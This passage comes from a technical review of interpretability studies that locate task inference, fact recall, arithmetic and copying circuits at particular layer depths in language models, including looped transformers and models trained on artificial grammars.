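1. Run "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the vector at the last arrow after some layer *L*. "Plum" is a dummy question, which keeps the real one out of the vector.
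2. Run "Corn →" with no examples.
3. At layer *L*, replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one, and let the later layers finish.

If the model answers "Yellow", the saved vector encoded the task. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a saved vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA 13B.

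| Task | Example | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | France → Paris | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Present to past tense | go → went | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | a → A | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| French to English | bonjour → hello | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Previous letter | b → a | 5 | 34 | 50 |

The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. A model given past-tense examples produced the past tense 96% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for "-ing" forms as the model processed the same prompts, it produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. The later layers had access to the examples, but their output mostly followed the vector.

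The best choice of *L* was an intermediate layer, and its number was similar in models with 32, 40 and 60 layers. This complicates comparisons by relative depth, because a layer halfway up a 32-layer model is only about a quarter of the way up a 60-layer one. If the layer number really stays the same, larger models infer the task at a smaller fraction of their depth.

### The heads that write the task

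Hendel and colleagues copied the whole residual stream, so they could not tell which components had written the task into it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They averaged each head's output *a* at the last token over many prompts that teach the same task. Then they ran a prompt with shuffled answers, so that its examples no longer taught anything, replaced one head's output with its average ā, and measured how much the right answer *y* gained:

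$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

The heads with the largest effects across tasks were mostly in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "Red" and "Green". The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of only 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

Todd and colleagues then added this vector to the stream at the last token of prompts without examples. They added it about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX-20B and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector carries.

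Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on it. Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector could instead be a list of likely answers, such as capital cities, which would raise their logits at any layer. They built a substitute vector that favoured the same 100 tokens through the output matrix. With the substitute, the model got 4.8% of antonyms right, compared with 48.2% with the original. For capitals, the figures were 58.1% and 83.2%, so a list of likely answers explains part of the effect on some tasks.

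*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mainly when they are taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. When a task combines independent subtasks, they represent only part of the task. The method did not work on Gemma 3 models.

### Where the task stands out most

These experiments measure where a vector can make the model perform a task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured where the task accounts for most of the model's own vector. They gave 12 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, prompts with 20 examples of one of 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' set. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at the colon after the final question to get one task vector per task. They then tested how well these 12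 vectors explain the vector *h* from a new prompt:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ is the combination of the task vectors closest to *h*, and h̄ is the average vector over all prompts. An *R*² of 1 means that the task vectors explain *h* completely. In every model, *R*² rose through the early layers, peaked at 0.51 to 0.70 and fell towards the output. Yan and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average *R*² in each model.

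The chosen layer varied between models, from 41% of the depth in Llama 3 8B to 50% in OLMo 3 7B and 71% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The lowest figures are from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose median accuracy across the tasks was only 8% and 17%, so these models may not have inferred many of the tasks. However, the chosen layer in Ministral 8B was at 42%, and its median accuracy was 73%. Gemma 3 4B is an exception because its task vectors also explained much of the variation in ordinary prose (*R*² = 0.38).

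This rule for choosing layers uses no intervention. The peak shows where the task is most prominent, but the model may have inferred it earlier. Todd and colleagues' vectors worked at about a third of the model's depth, before any of these peaks. Yan and colleagues leave causal tests in pretrained models to future work.

### A tentative link to three stages

Most of Yan and colleagues' evidence about stages comes from small transformers they trained themselves. One six-layer model learned sequences from three Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each token after the previous one. The "task" is to work out which chain produced the sequence. At the middle layers, the vector after *t* tokens is roughly

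$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where μ is an average for that position, θ is the task vector of each chain, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β add up to 1 and closely follow the probability of each chain given the tokens so far. If a sequence makes the first chain 80% likely, its weight is close to 0.8.

Yan and colleagues then measured how much of the variance each kind of information explains after accounting for the others. Counting layers from 0, the chain's identity explained 3–5% at layers 0–1, about 70% at layers 2–3 and 42% at layer 5. The model's prediction explained about 4–5% at the first two layers and 86% at the last.

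They tentatively suggest that early layers compute general statistics, middle layers hold a summary of the task, and late layers re-encode it for the next token. They note that this matches earlier work on stages of inference, including the four-stage scheme of Lad and colleagues, but they did not test that scheme. How the last layers re-encode the task is still unknown.

Two other results suggest that the depth of task inference depends on the task. When the next token depended on the previous three tokens instead of one, the best layer was one layer deeper. The shift was larger, and toward earlier layers, when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read up to 128 statements by one persona, such as a psychopath, and had to continue the list. The personas were most distinct at layer 6 of 32, counting from 1, a relative depth of 0.19 rather than 0.41. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, they were most distinct at the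 first layer. Yan and colleagues explain that a single attention layer can pool the statements because their order doesn't matter. The comparison is imperfect, since they chose these layers by a different rule and the personas were still readable at layer 12.

### Mid-depth inference and late copying

Both cases follow the order of the four-stage scheme. In the Mary sentence, the model mostly rules out "John" before it copies anything, though it could have promoted both names and then lowered the score for "John". In prompts with examples, information about the task has to reach the last token before later layers can apply the task.

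The depths fit the general schemes reasonably well, with one exception in copying. GPT-2 small detects the repeated name at 0.08 to 0.58 and promotes "Mary" at 0.83 to 0.92, both within the margin. The suppressing heads bring information to the last token at 0.67 to 0.75, too late for a step that should happen near the midpoint. These heads also fall within the compression phase of the three-phase scheme, but the copying heads suit its refinement phase, which includes sharply focused attention. Word tasks fit better, because the vector works from about 0.33 and stands out most near the middle in most models. Persona tasks are harder to fit, since the model seems to identify them much earlier.

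In task inference, attention heads first collect the task from the examples, as the 2024 version of the four-stage scheme predicts. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes that MLPs then apply the task to the new question and direct what information later attention layers exchange. The sequence may instead begin with an MLP, as in the small trained models of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), where the first MLP encodes pairs of tokens and an attention head then averages these encodings into a task vector.

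Copying a name doesn't fit the rule that attention works early and MLPs work late. Attention heads detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other name as the answer. Two more heads in the last two layers lower the logit of "Mary", perhaps to make the model less confident. In the four-stage scheme, MLPs do this late work. One small model isn't enough evidence to reject the scheme, but attention also extracts facts late in GPT-2 XL. In both cases, attention can bring the answer to the last token from an earlier one. When adding numbers, the model has to compute the answer at the last token instead, and MLPs do most of the late work.

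## Different tasks compared in the same model

The cases so far come from separate papers. GPT-2 small copies a name at a relative depth of 0.83 to 0.92, and Llama 3 8B computes a sum between 0.53 and 0.78, but the difference could come from the task, the model, the prompts or the method. A few studies test one model on several tasks using the same method, so the task is the main difference.

### One late layer for sums, lookups and facts

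Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of the total MLP effect comes from last-token MLPs in the upper half of GPT-J when it computes sums. They then repeated the measurement on two other tasks. In one, the model reads a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" In the other, it completes facts, with pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject.

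| Task in GPT-J | Share of the MLP effect from late last-token MLPs |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic with number words | 27.8% |
| Reading a number from the prompt | 8.7% |
| Completing a fact | 4.2% |

Reading a number is a useful control because the answer is a number but the model has nothing to calculate. The late MLPs' low share of the total effect on this task means that they aren't simply where GPT-J produces numbers. Their share in factual recall is harder to interpret, because early MLPs at the subject have a large effect there, which lowers the late MLPs' share even if their own effect stays the same.

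The layer 19 MLP (relative depth 0.68) had the largest effect of the late last-token MLPs on all of these tasks. To test whether the same dimensions of its output were responsible each time, Stolfo and colleagues swapped them one at a time and ranked all 4,096 by effect. They call these dimensions neurons, a word most other studies use for the MLP's hidden units. They then compared the top 400 for each pair of tasks. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with words shared 50% of them, and arithmetic and number reading shared 22–23%. Arithmetic and facts shared 9–10%, about the 9.8% (400/4,096) expected by chance.

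In GPT-J, the late MLP site is at the same depth and token for every task, but how much it contributes to the computation and which dimensions it uses depend on the task. Whether the site appears can also depend on whether the model has learned the task. Pythia 2.8B was poor at three-number sums, and its only strong last-token MLP was in the final layer. After training on these sums raised its accuracy to about 40%, a site appeared in the middle-to-late layers, and the late MLP share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

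### Two copying tasks with mostly the same heads

Tasks that need similar steps share much more. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. One is the gift task that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. In both tasks the answer appears in the prompt, but the prompts have little else in common.

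Path patching showed the same sequence in both tasks. Heads in the first half of the model detect that a word has occurred before (a name in one task, "pencil" in the other). Other heads bring this information to the last token, where copying heads use it to select what to copy. The copying heads were largely the same heads in both tasks, in layers 15 to 19. If layers are numbered from 0, as is usual for GPT-2, these are at relative depths 0.67 to 0.83.

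The tasks differ in the middle step. For names, suppressing heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads in layers 11 and 12 steer them toward the object the question is about. At least one of the suppressing heads is also in layer 12, so these opposite effects occur at about the same depth.

The 78% overlap is based on the heads in the top 2% at each stage of the patching. The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads. Four others appear only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues concede that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and a different cut-off would change the percentage.

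An intervention gives better evidence that the two tasks use one mechanism. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The suppressing heads were active on these questions but spread their signal over all the colours, so they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues made four heads behave as they do on the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as the name circuit predicts.

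By contrast, Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for comparing two numbers in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

### How much unrelated tasks overlap

A high overlap between two tasks' circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measure this baseline in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the gift task, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and two sets of science exam questions.

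For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and every MLP and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its prompts. They compare the circuits of two tasks, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 30 components that share 20 have a Jaccard index of 20/40 = 0.5. Merullo and colleagues' 78% is also a Jaccard index, but they counted only attention heads. The average across Li and Subramani's tasks was 0.56, so addition and science questions appear to use many of the same components.

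They then tested whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on another task's. Let Δ be the accuracy that task *A* loses when they set the circuit of task *B* to zero. The specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing addition's circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing any one of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 40, the gap is 20 points. For whole components, the average gap was 0.7 points, so removing another task's circuit lowered performance almost as much as removing the task's own.

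Part of the overlap follows from counting each MLP as a single component. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs and 208 attention heads, and a circuit in it has about 24 components, nearly all of them MLPs. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 MLPs, they must share at least 22, so their overlap index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Two tasks can also need the same MLP but use different neurons among its thousands.

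Li and Subramani therefore repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons. The average gap rose to 29.4 points, and the circuits of most pairs of tasks barely overlapped. But neuron circuits vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so they are more specific to single prompts than to tasks. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The figure was 89% for circuits of whole components, which are much the same for every task.

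The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani scored components by two methods that estimate patching effects from gradients instead of patching each component separately. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under one of the methods. The method with the higher overlap between tasks also placed circuits in earlier layers. When two papers report different depths for two tasks, the difference may therefore come from their methods.

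In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLPs and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token. Another, in layer 15 (57% of the way through the model if layers are numbered from 0), attends from the last token to the tokens the task needs. In addition, 34% of its attention went to the digits, and in the gift task, 47% went to the names. This looks like a general fetching step near the middle of the model, where the four-stage scheme would put it, though Li and Subramani looked at only 16 prompts per task and didn't test what the head does on its own.

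### Shared heads with different jobs

A head shared by two tasks may play a different role in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts that state whether there are arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The instruction asks either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C, and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

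They nudged the output of one attention head and measured the response in later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the instruction changed from the path to the direct arrow, the first chosen head's effect on the third more than doubled, and its effect on the second changed sign. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they also added a vector to an early layer, which made the model read a different arrow from the one named in the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to that arrow, and the shift tended to grow with depth.

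The heads were at the same depth in both tasks and arguably had the same general job of finding the fact requested in the instruction. A stage scheme describes that job, but not which fact the heads find or what later layers do with it.

Different components can also do the same job. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, such as counting objects and naming the country of a landmark, in both text and image form. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components, after correcting for the overlap expected between random circuits. The overlap was 38% at the last token, 12% at the question, and close to zero at the text or image itself.

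They then swapped matching parts of the two circuits. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, hardly changed how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. When they swapped the components that process the image or the text, the circuit no longer reproduced it. The models thus seem to process the question and produce the answer in the same way for images and text, though with partly different heads and neurons, but to read the image differently from the text.

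Circuits can overlap little even within what researchers call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) splits four tasks, including the gift task and arithmetic, into 32 variants and finds that circuits for some variants fail on others. Overlap poorly predicted these failures. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 when neither variant's circuit worked on the other and 0.54 when both did.

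### Which layers each task needs

These comparisons are mostly about which components tasks share. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also examines where the shared and specialised components are, across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. The tasks include the gift task, comparing numbers, naming capitals, choosing the right verb form and choosing a pronoun.

Their method needs no contrasting prompts. For each task they write 100 prompts with five paraphrases each. They calculate how the model's weights should change to improve the answer, and average over the paraphrases to remove the effect of wording. They then find the main directions of these changes in each layer. An attention head counts as universal if it scores highly and its directions agree across most tasks, and as specific if it matters for one task or one family of related tasks.

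| Layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.08–0.25 | Nine universal heads |
| 3–6 | 0.33–0.58 | None with a family or task label |
| 7–11 | 0.67–1.00 | Heads for one task or family |

Of the results from studies that compare tasks within one model, this one best fits the idea of stages. The early heads helped on all twelve tasks, and the heads specific to the gift task include several of the suppressing and copying heads that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Both stage schemes would lead one to expect roughly this order, with general processing before specialised processing.

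Some details fit less well. The middle layers are not idle, because the gift circuit of Wang and colleagues has heads in layers 3 to 6 that detect the repeated name. Heads that only a few unrelated tasks use fail every test for a label, which could explain the gap. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, two late heads for comparing numbers lowered the score on the gift task by 0.50, more than they raised it on number comparison (0.32 and 0.40), although the researchers say these heads affect no other task.

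*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* deletes one layer at a time and concludes that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones.

| Task | Model | How the test scores an answer | Layers whose removal hurts most | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood of each option | Early | 30 points |
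| Looking up a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood of each option | First few | 80 points |
| Multiple-choice maths | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood of each option | Early, and less so middle | 6 points |
| School maths problems | Qwen3 8B | Answer the model writes | 6, 23 and 35 of 36, counted from 0 | Over 50 points |

The last row differs from the others in scoring as well as task, and scoring alone can produce the pattern. The same MMLU questions depended only on the earliest layers when the test compared the likelihoods of the answer options, but also on middle and deep layers when the model had to write its answer.

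A long answer should make every layer look more important, whatever the question is. Suppose that deleting a layer spoils 1% of the tokens a model writes. This would rarely affect a one-token answer, but a 100-token solution would have no spoiled tokens only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

The fairest comparison in the table is between plausible endings and multiple-choice maths, which were tested on the same model with the same scoring method. Maths depended on a somewhat wider range of layers, but the effect was small. The school maths results also differ between experiments. One points to middle and deep layers, while another, which compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, points to shallow and middle layers.

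### What moves a task to another depth

If the model determines the depth at which a step occurs, that depth should stay the same across tasks but differ between models. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) tests this with two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (28 layers) and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (32 layers), and two programming languages, Python and Rust.

For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as a "for" loop, Wilam collects the MLP neurons that are active on every prompt containing the construct. Some respond only to the word "for", so Wilam removes the neurons that are also active when the word appears in another role, for example inside a string. The concept fraction is the proportion that remains, so if 200 neurons are active on every loop and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, the fraction is 0.25.

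Qwen and DeepSeek had similar rankings of constructs by concept fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The fraction peaked at layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, and in each model the peak layers were about the same for both languages. Wilam concludes that what a model represents depends on the task, while the layers where it is represented depend on the model.

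The evidence for where the circuits sit is weaker than the size of the gap between the models suggests. For the six constructs whose circuits Wilam follows through the layers, DeepSeek had almost no active neurons before layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layers 6 and 7 may rest on very few neurons. The same absolute threshold defined an active neuron in both models, although typical activation sizes may differ between them. The ablation tests cover only Python in Qwen, where four of the seven constructs gave clear results, with the strongest effects at layers 18 to 21. Two programming languages are also much more alike than arithmetic and factual recall, so the design has little chance of showing that the task changes which layers a circuit uses.

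A model can carry out the same task in different places depending on the form of the input. In the vision-language models, the vectors at image tokens come to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after other tokens have already read from them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues copied these late vectors back into earlier layers, using the same back-patching that can correct wrong answers to two-step questions. Accuracy on image questions rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to text. They picked the best pair of layers for each model and task, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated, but doing the same with text prompts helped less in 79% of cases. The model seems to finish converting the input into a form it can use at a later layer for images than for text, even when the question is the same.

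Retraining can also shift the circuit for one task to earlier layers without doing the same for another. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions retrained to fill in blanks in any order. For Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the circuit's average depth moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. The circuit for the gift task showed no consistent move to earlier layers. This suggests that the model alone does not determine a circuit's depth.

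### The cases side by side

The next table shows the traced computations from all the cases on one scale, counting the first layer as layer 1. "Not separated" means that the researchers intervened on or read the whole vector, so the result doesn't distinguish the effects of attention from those of MLPs.

| Task and step | Model | Relative depth | Token | Component | Study and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
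| **Fact:** loading facts about the subject | GPT-2 XL | 0.29–0.48 | Last of the name | MLP | Meng and colleagues, restoring after noise |
| Name needs no more processing | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 on average | Name | Not separated | Hochman and colleagues, locking the name |
| Extracting the answer | GPT-2 XL | 0.60–0.79 | Last | Attention | Meng and colleagues, restoring after noise |
| Answer present | Llama 3 8B | From about 0.65 | Last | Not separated | Agarwal, copying vectors |
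| **Sum:** fetching the numbers | GPT-J | 0.39–0.64 | Last | Attention | Stolfo and colleagues, swapping outputs |
| Fetching the numbers | Llama 3 8B | 0.50–0.53 | Last | Attention | Mamidanna and colleagues, making tokens wait |
| Computing the result | GPT-J | 0.54–1.00 | Last | MLP | Kantamneni and Tegmark, patching MLPs |
| Computing the result | Llama 3 8B | 0.53–0.78 | Last | MLP | Baeumel and colleagues, swapping neurons |
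| **Translation:** setting the output language | Llama 2 7B | 0.41–0.53 | Last | Not separated | Dumas and colleagues, copying vectors |
| Bringing in the concept | Llama 2 7B | 0.53–0.66 | Last | Not separated | Dumas and colleagues, copying vectors |
| **Fact in another language:** converting the answer | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.82–1.00 | Last | MLP | Lu and colleagues, logit lens and restoring |
| **Two-step question:** finding the middle entity | Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | Subject | Not separated | Biran and colleagues, Patchscopes |
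| Finding the answer | Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | Last | Not separated | Biran and colleagues, Patchscopes |
| **Copying a name:** detecting the repeat | GPT-2 small | 0.08–0.58 | Repeated name | Attention | Wang and colleagues, path patching |
| Copying the other name | GPT-2 small | 0.83–0.92 | Last | Attention | Wang and colleagues, path patching |
| **Copying a colour:** reading the question | GPT-2 medium | 0.50–0.54 | Last | Attention | Merullo and colleagues, path patching |
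| Copying the colour | GPT-2 medium | 0.67–0.83 | Last | Attention | Merullo and colleagues, path patching |
| **Task from examples:** task vector takes effect | GPT-J | About 0.32 | Last | Attention | Todd and colleagues, adding a vector |
| Task vector most prominent | 12 models | 0.41–0.71 | Last | Not separated | Yan and colleagues, variance explained |
| **Code:** recognising a construct | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.61–0.68 | Last | MLP | Wilam, active neurons |
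| Recognising a construct | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.19–0.22 | Last | MLP | Wilam, active neurons |

The table is most reliable for the order of steps within one task, as long as the rows come from the same study. Meng and colleagues used one method to trace both the loading and the extraction of facts in GPT-2 XL, so we can conclude that loading happens before extraction in that model. The width of a range is less informative because it can reflect a wide patching window, the spread of several heads or an average over prompts.

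Depths can be compared across tasks only when the model and method are both the same, which is true of few rows. The closest match is in Llama 3 8B, where Yan (for sums) and Agarwal (for facts) both replaced the last token's vector with one from another prompt. Their depths, 0.53 and about 0.65, differ by barely more than the margin of 0.1 and by far less than the 0.5 that would rule out a common boundary. Agarwal also tested only every second layer and used a lower threshold for success, so the true gap could be a layer or two smaller or larger. Rows with different methods can contradict each other, as those for one-step and two-step questions in the same model do.

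The component column is more reliable, because a study that separates attention from MLPs usually does so with one method in one model. But Li and Subramani found that gradient-based scores can give a different mix of heads and MLPs for the same task. None of the rows rules out other routes to the same answer, such as the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts.

The rows are also a poor sample of what language models do. Researchers chose prompts with short answers, usually one token, that the model gets right, and repeatedly studied the same few models. Averaging the depth column would therefore not give a stage boundary for ordinary text, where most tokens are neither sums nor facts.

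## Models with repeated layers, other data or a known task structure

Stages could have at least three causes. First, the early layers must turn tokens into useful vectors, and the last layers must turn a vector into a prediction. Second, some steps of a task need the results of others. Third, training may settle on one of several layouts that would work. Comparing ordinary language models can't separate these causes, because they all take tokens as input, predict tokens and learn from similar text. Looped models, models trained on artificial grammars and models for tables each differ from ordinary language models in some of these conditions.

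### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it predicts a token, so it can do more computation without more weights. Some also have layers that run only once, a prelude before the loop and a coda after it. Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models with ordinary ones.

| Model | Layers in prelude, loop, coda | Loops in training | Correlation with an ordinary model |
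|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | −0.24 |

The correlation compares the mixing scores (how widely tokens spread their attention) of the looped model and an ordinary model, layer by layer through the prelude, one loop and the coda. The ordinary model is Llama 3.2 1B, except for Parcae, where it is a version of the same size trained with a single pass. Retrofitted Llama's high correlation is weak evidence, because its developers made it by adding a loop to Llama 3.2 1B. Parcae's correlation is better evidence, since both versions were trained from scratch.

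Ouro goes through the whole sequence of stages in each of its four loops. If the stages stretched over the whole run, it would mix mainly in the first loop and refine mainly in the last. In retrofitted Llama, the prelude and coda perform the first and last stages once, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

Some repetition is unavoidable because every loop uses the same weights. Suppose the loop has layers *B*₁ to *B*ₖ and has settled, so that its output *X* equals its input. Applying *B*₁ to both sides of that equation gives

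$$B_1(B_k(\dots B_2(Y)\dots)) = Y, \qquad Y = B_1(X)$$

The vectors after the first layer therefore also return unchanged after a full cycle, and by the same argument so do the vectors after every other layer. Each layer then receives the same input in every loop and must produce the same attention pattern. Three of the four models settle in this way, and Ouro's patterns also change little over its first loops. So the repetition is weak evidence about stages. But one loop of Ouro or one pass through Parcae resembles a complete ordinary model, which is more informative because weight sharing doesn't require it.

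### Where the prediction appears

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Huginn and Ouro 2.6B. Ouro is trained on its predictions at the end of every loop, and at each of those points the logit lens gives the token the model eventually outputs an average probability of 0.61 to 0.65. The early layers of the next loop then move the vectors away from that prediction, so logit-lens accuracy falls and rises again within each later loop. Huginn is trained only on the output of the coda. Its logit-lens probability stays between 0.02 and 0.045 from the third loop onwards, then jumps to 0.47 at the coda. In both models, the prediction becomes clear where training requires one, which supports the view that the output end causes the last stage.

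The number of loops a model needs depends on the question. Wang and Reid followed individual answers in Ouro with a Jacobian lens, which uses the model's own derivatives to estimate how a vector at one layer affects a later one. When Ouro was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens ranked "Paris" first by the end of the first loop. For the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth. These are single prompts, but they suggest that harder questions take more passes through the same sequence.

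However, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that each loop updates every token position at once, so the number of loops need not match the number of steps in the task.

### Measures that show no stages

Neither Huginn's mixing scores nor its matrix entropy, which measures compression, shows recognisable stages. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's design, which normalises the residual stream at every layer and so keeps the BOS vector from growing. To test this, they took retrofitted Llama and removed the output of the MLP that lengthens the BOS vector, and the stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. In Huginn, though, linear probes on multiple-choice questions became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. The pattern of mixing and compression therefore depends on an architectural choice, and a model can improve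 its representations without that pattern.

The compression measure also fails in Ouro, where entropy changes from loop to loop and doesn't follow the ordinary pattern, probably because Ouro normalises the stream after each loop. Counts of prediction neurons can't show any change between loops, since they depend only on the weights. Wang and Reid found that concepts seemed to accumulate with depth in Huginn when they used lenses aimed at only four of its sixteen loops. The trend disappeared when they used a lens for every loop, because it had come from the unequal distances between the layers and the lenses' targets.

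### How training shapes the loop

Scoring every loop during training might push each one to imitate a complete model. To check, Blayney and colleagues trained small models from random weights, running four loops each time and scoring only the final prediction. Mixing stages still formed inside every loop, whether it had 4, 8 or 12 layers. The match with an ordinary 12-layer model was closest when the looped model had a prelude and a coda and did not receive its original input again at each loop.

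Ouro 2.6B gives stronger evidence that training history matters. Its developers trained a 24-layer loop, duplicated the layers to make a 48-layer loop, and continued training. The resulting model goes through a Llama-like mixing sequence twice per loop, once in each half. If the ends of the network or the task determined the layout, one sequence should have spread over all 48 layers. The two halves may still have different functions. On one prompt, Wang and Reid found related concepts somewhat more readable in layers 24–40, counting from 0, than elsewhere in the loop.

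Training can also limit how many loops the stages stay in place. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of Parcae 140M with at most 16 loops, and multiplied the old state by a fixed number ρ at the start of each loop. At ρ = 0.25, ignoring what the layers add, only a sixteenth of the old state remains after two loops, and the stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops. At ρ = 1, the old state never fades, and the stages drifted when the model ran for more loops than in training.

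### Grammars with a known number of levels

Nobody knows how many steps a prediction requires in ordinary text, but an artificial grammar can fix the number. Parley (2026) built one with three levels in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. A starting symbol splits into two or three symbols, each of those splits again, and after three rounds the symbols form a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has 8 possible symbols. A small GPT-2-style transformer receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

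Since the rules are known, Parley could calculate the best possible prediction for a reader who knows only some levels of them. Take sentences in which every symbol splits into three. The grammar allows a quarter of all possible triples, so the two tokens before the last leave about 8 × ¼ = 2 candidates. With each further level of rules, the expected number of candidates becomes

$$N_k = 1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m N_{k-1} - 1}{v^3 - 1}$$

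where *v* = 8 is the number of symbols and *m* = 16 the number of three-way rules per symbol. The 1 counts the right token, and the rest counts wrong tokens that still fit. Two levels leave about 1.4 candidates and three levels about 1.3. The lowest achievable loss is roughly the logarithm of *N*.

Parley trained a three-layer model on these fixed trees and fitted linear probes to the last position after every layer. After layer *k*, the probes could recover the best prediction that uses *k* levels. This is the clearest case of a task's dependencies determining which layer computes what, although a model with three layers for three levels has few other ways to arrange the computation.

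Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found a similar match with a different kind of transformer, in which every position can attend to the whole sequence. They used four layers for trees with four levels, and attention covered longer distances from layer to layer, following the tree. They also trained models on data without the correlations above a chosen level. Those models matched an exact algorithm that assumes the same reduced structure, even when tested on complete trees, so the layers had learned the dependencies in their training data.

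### When the model has more layers than levels

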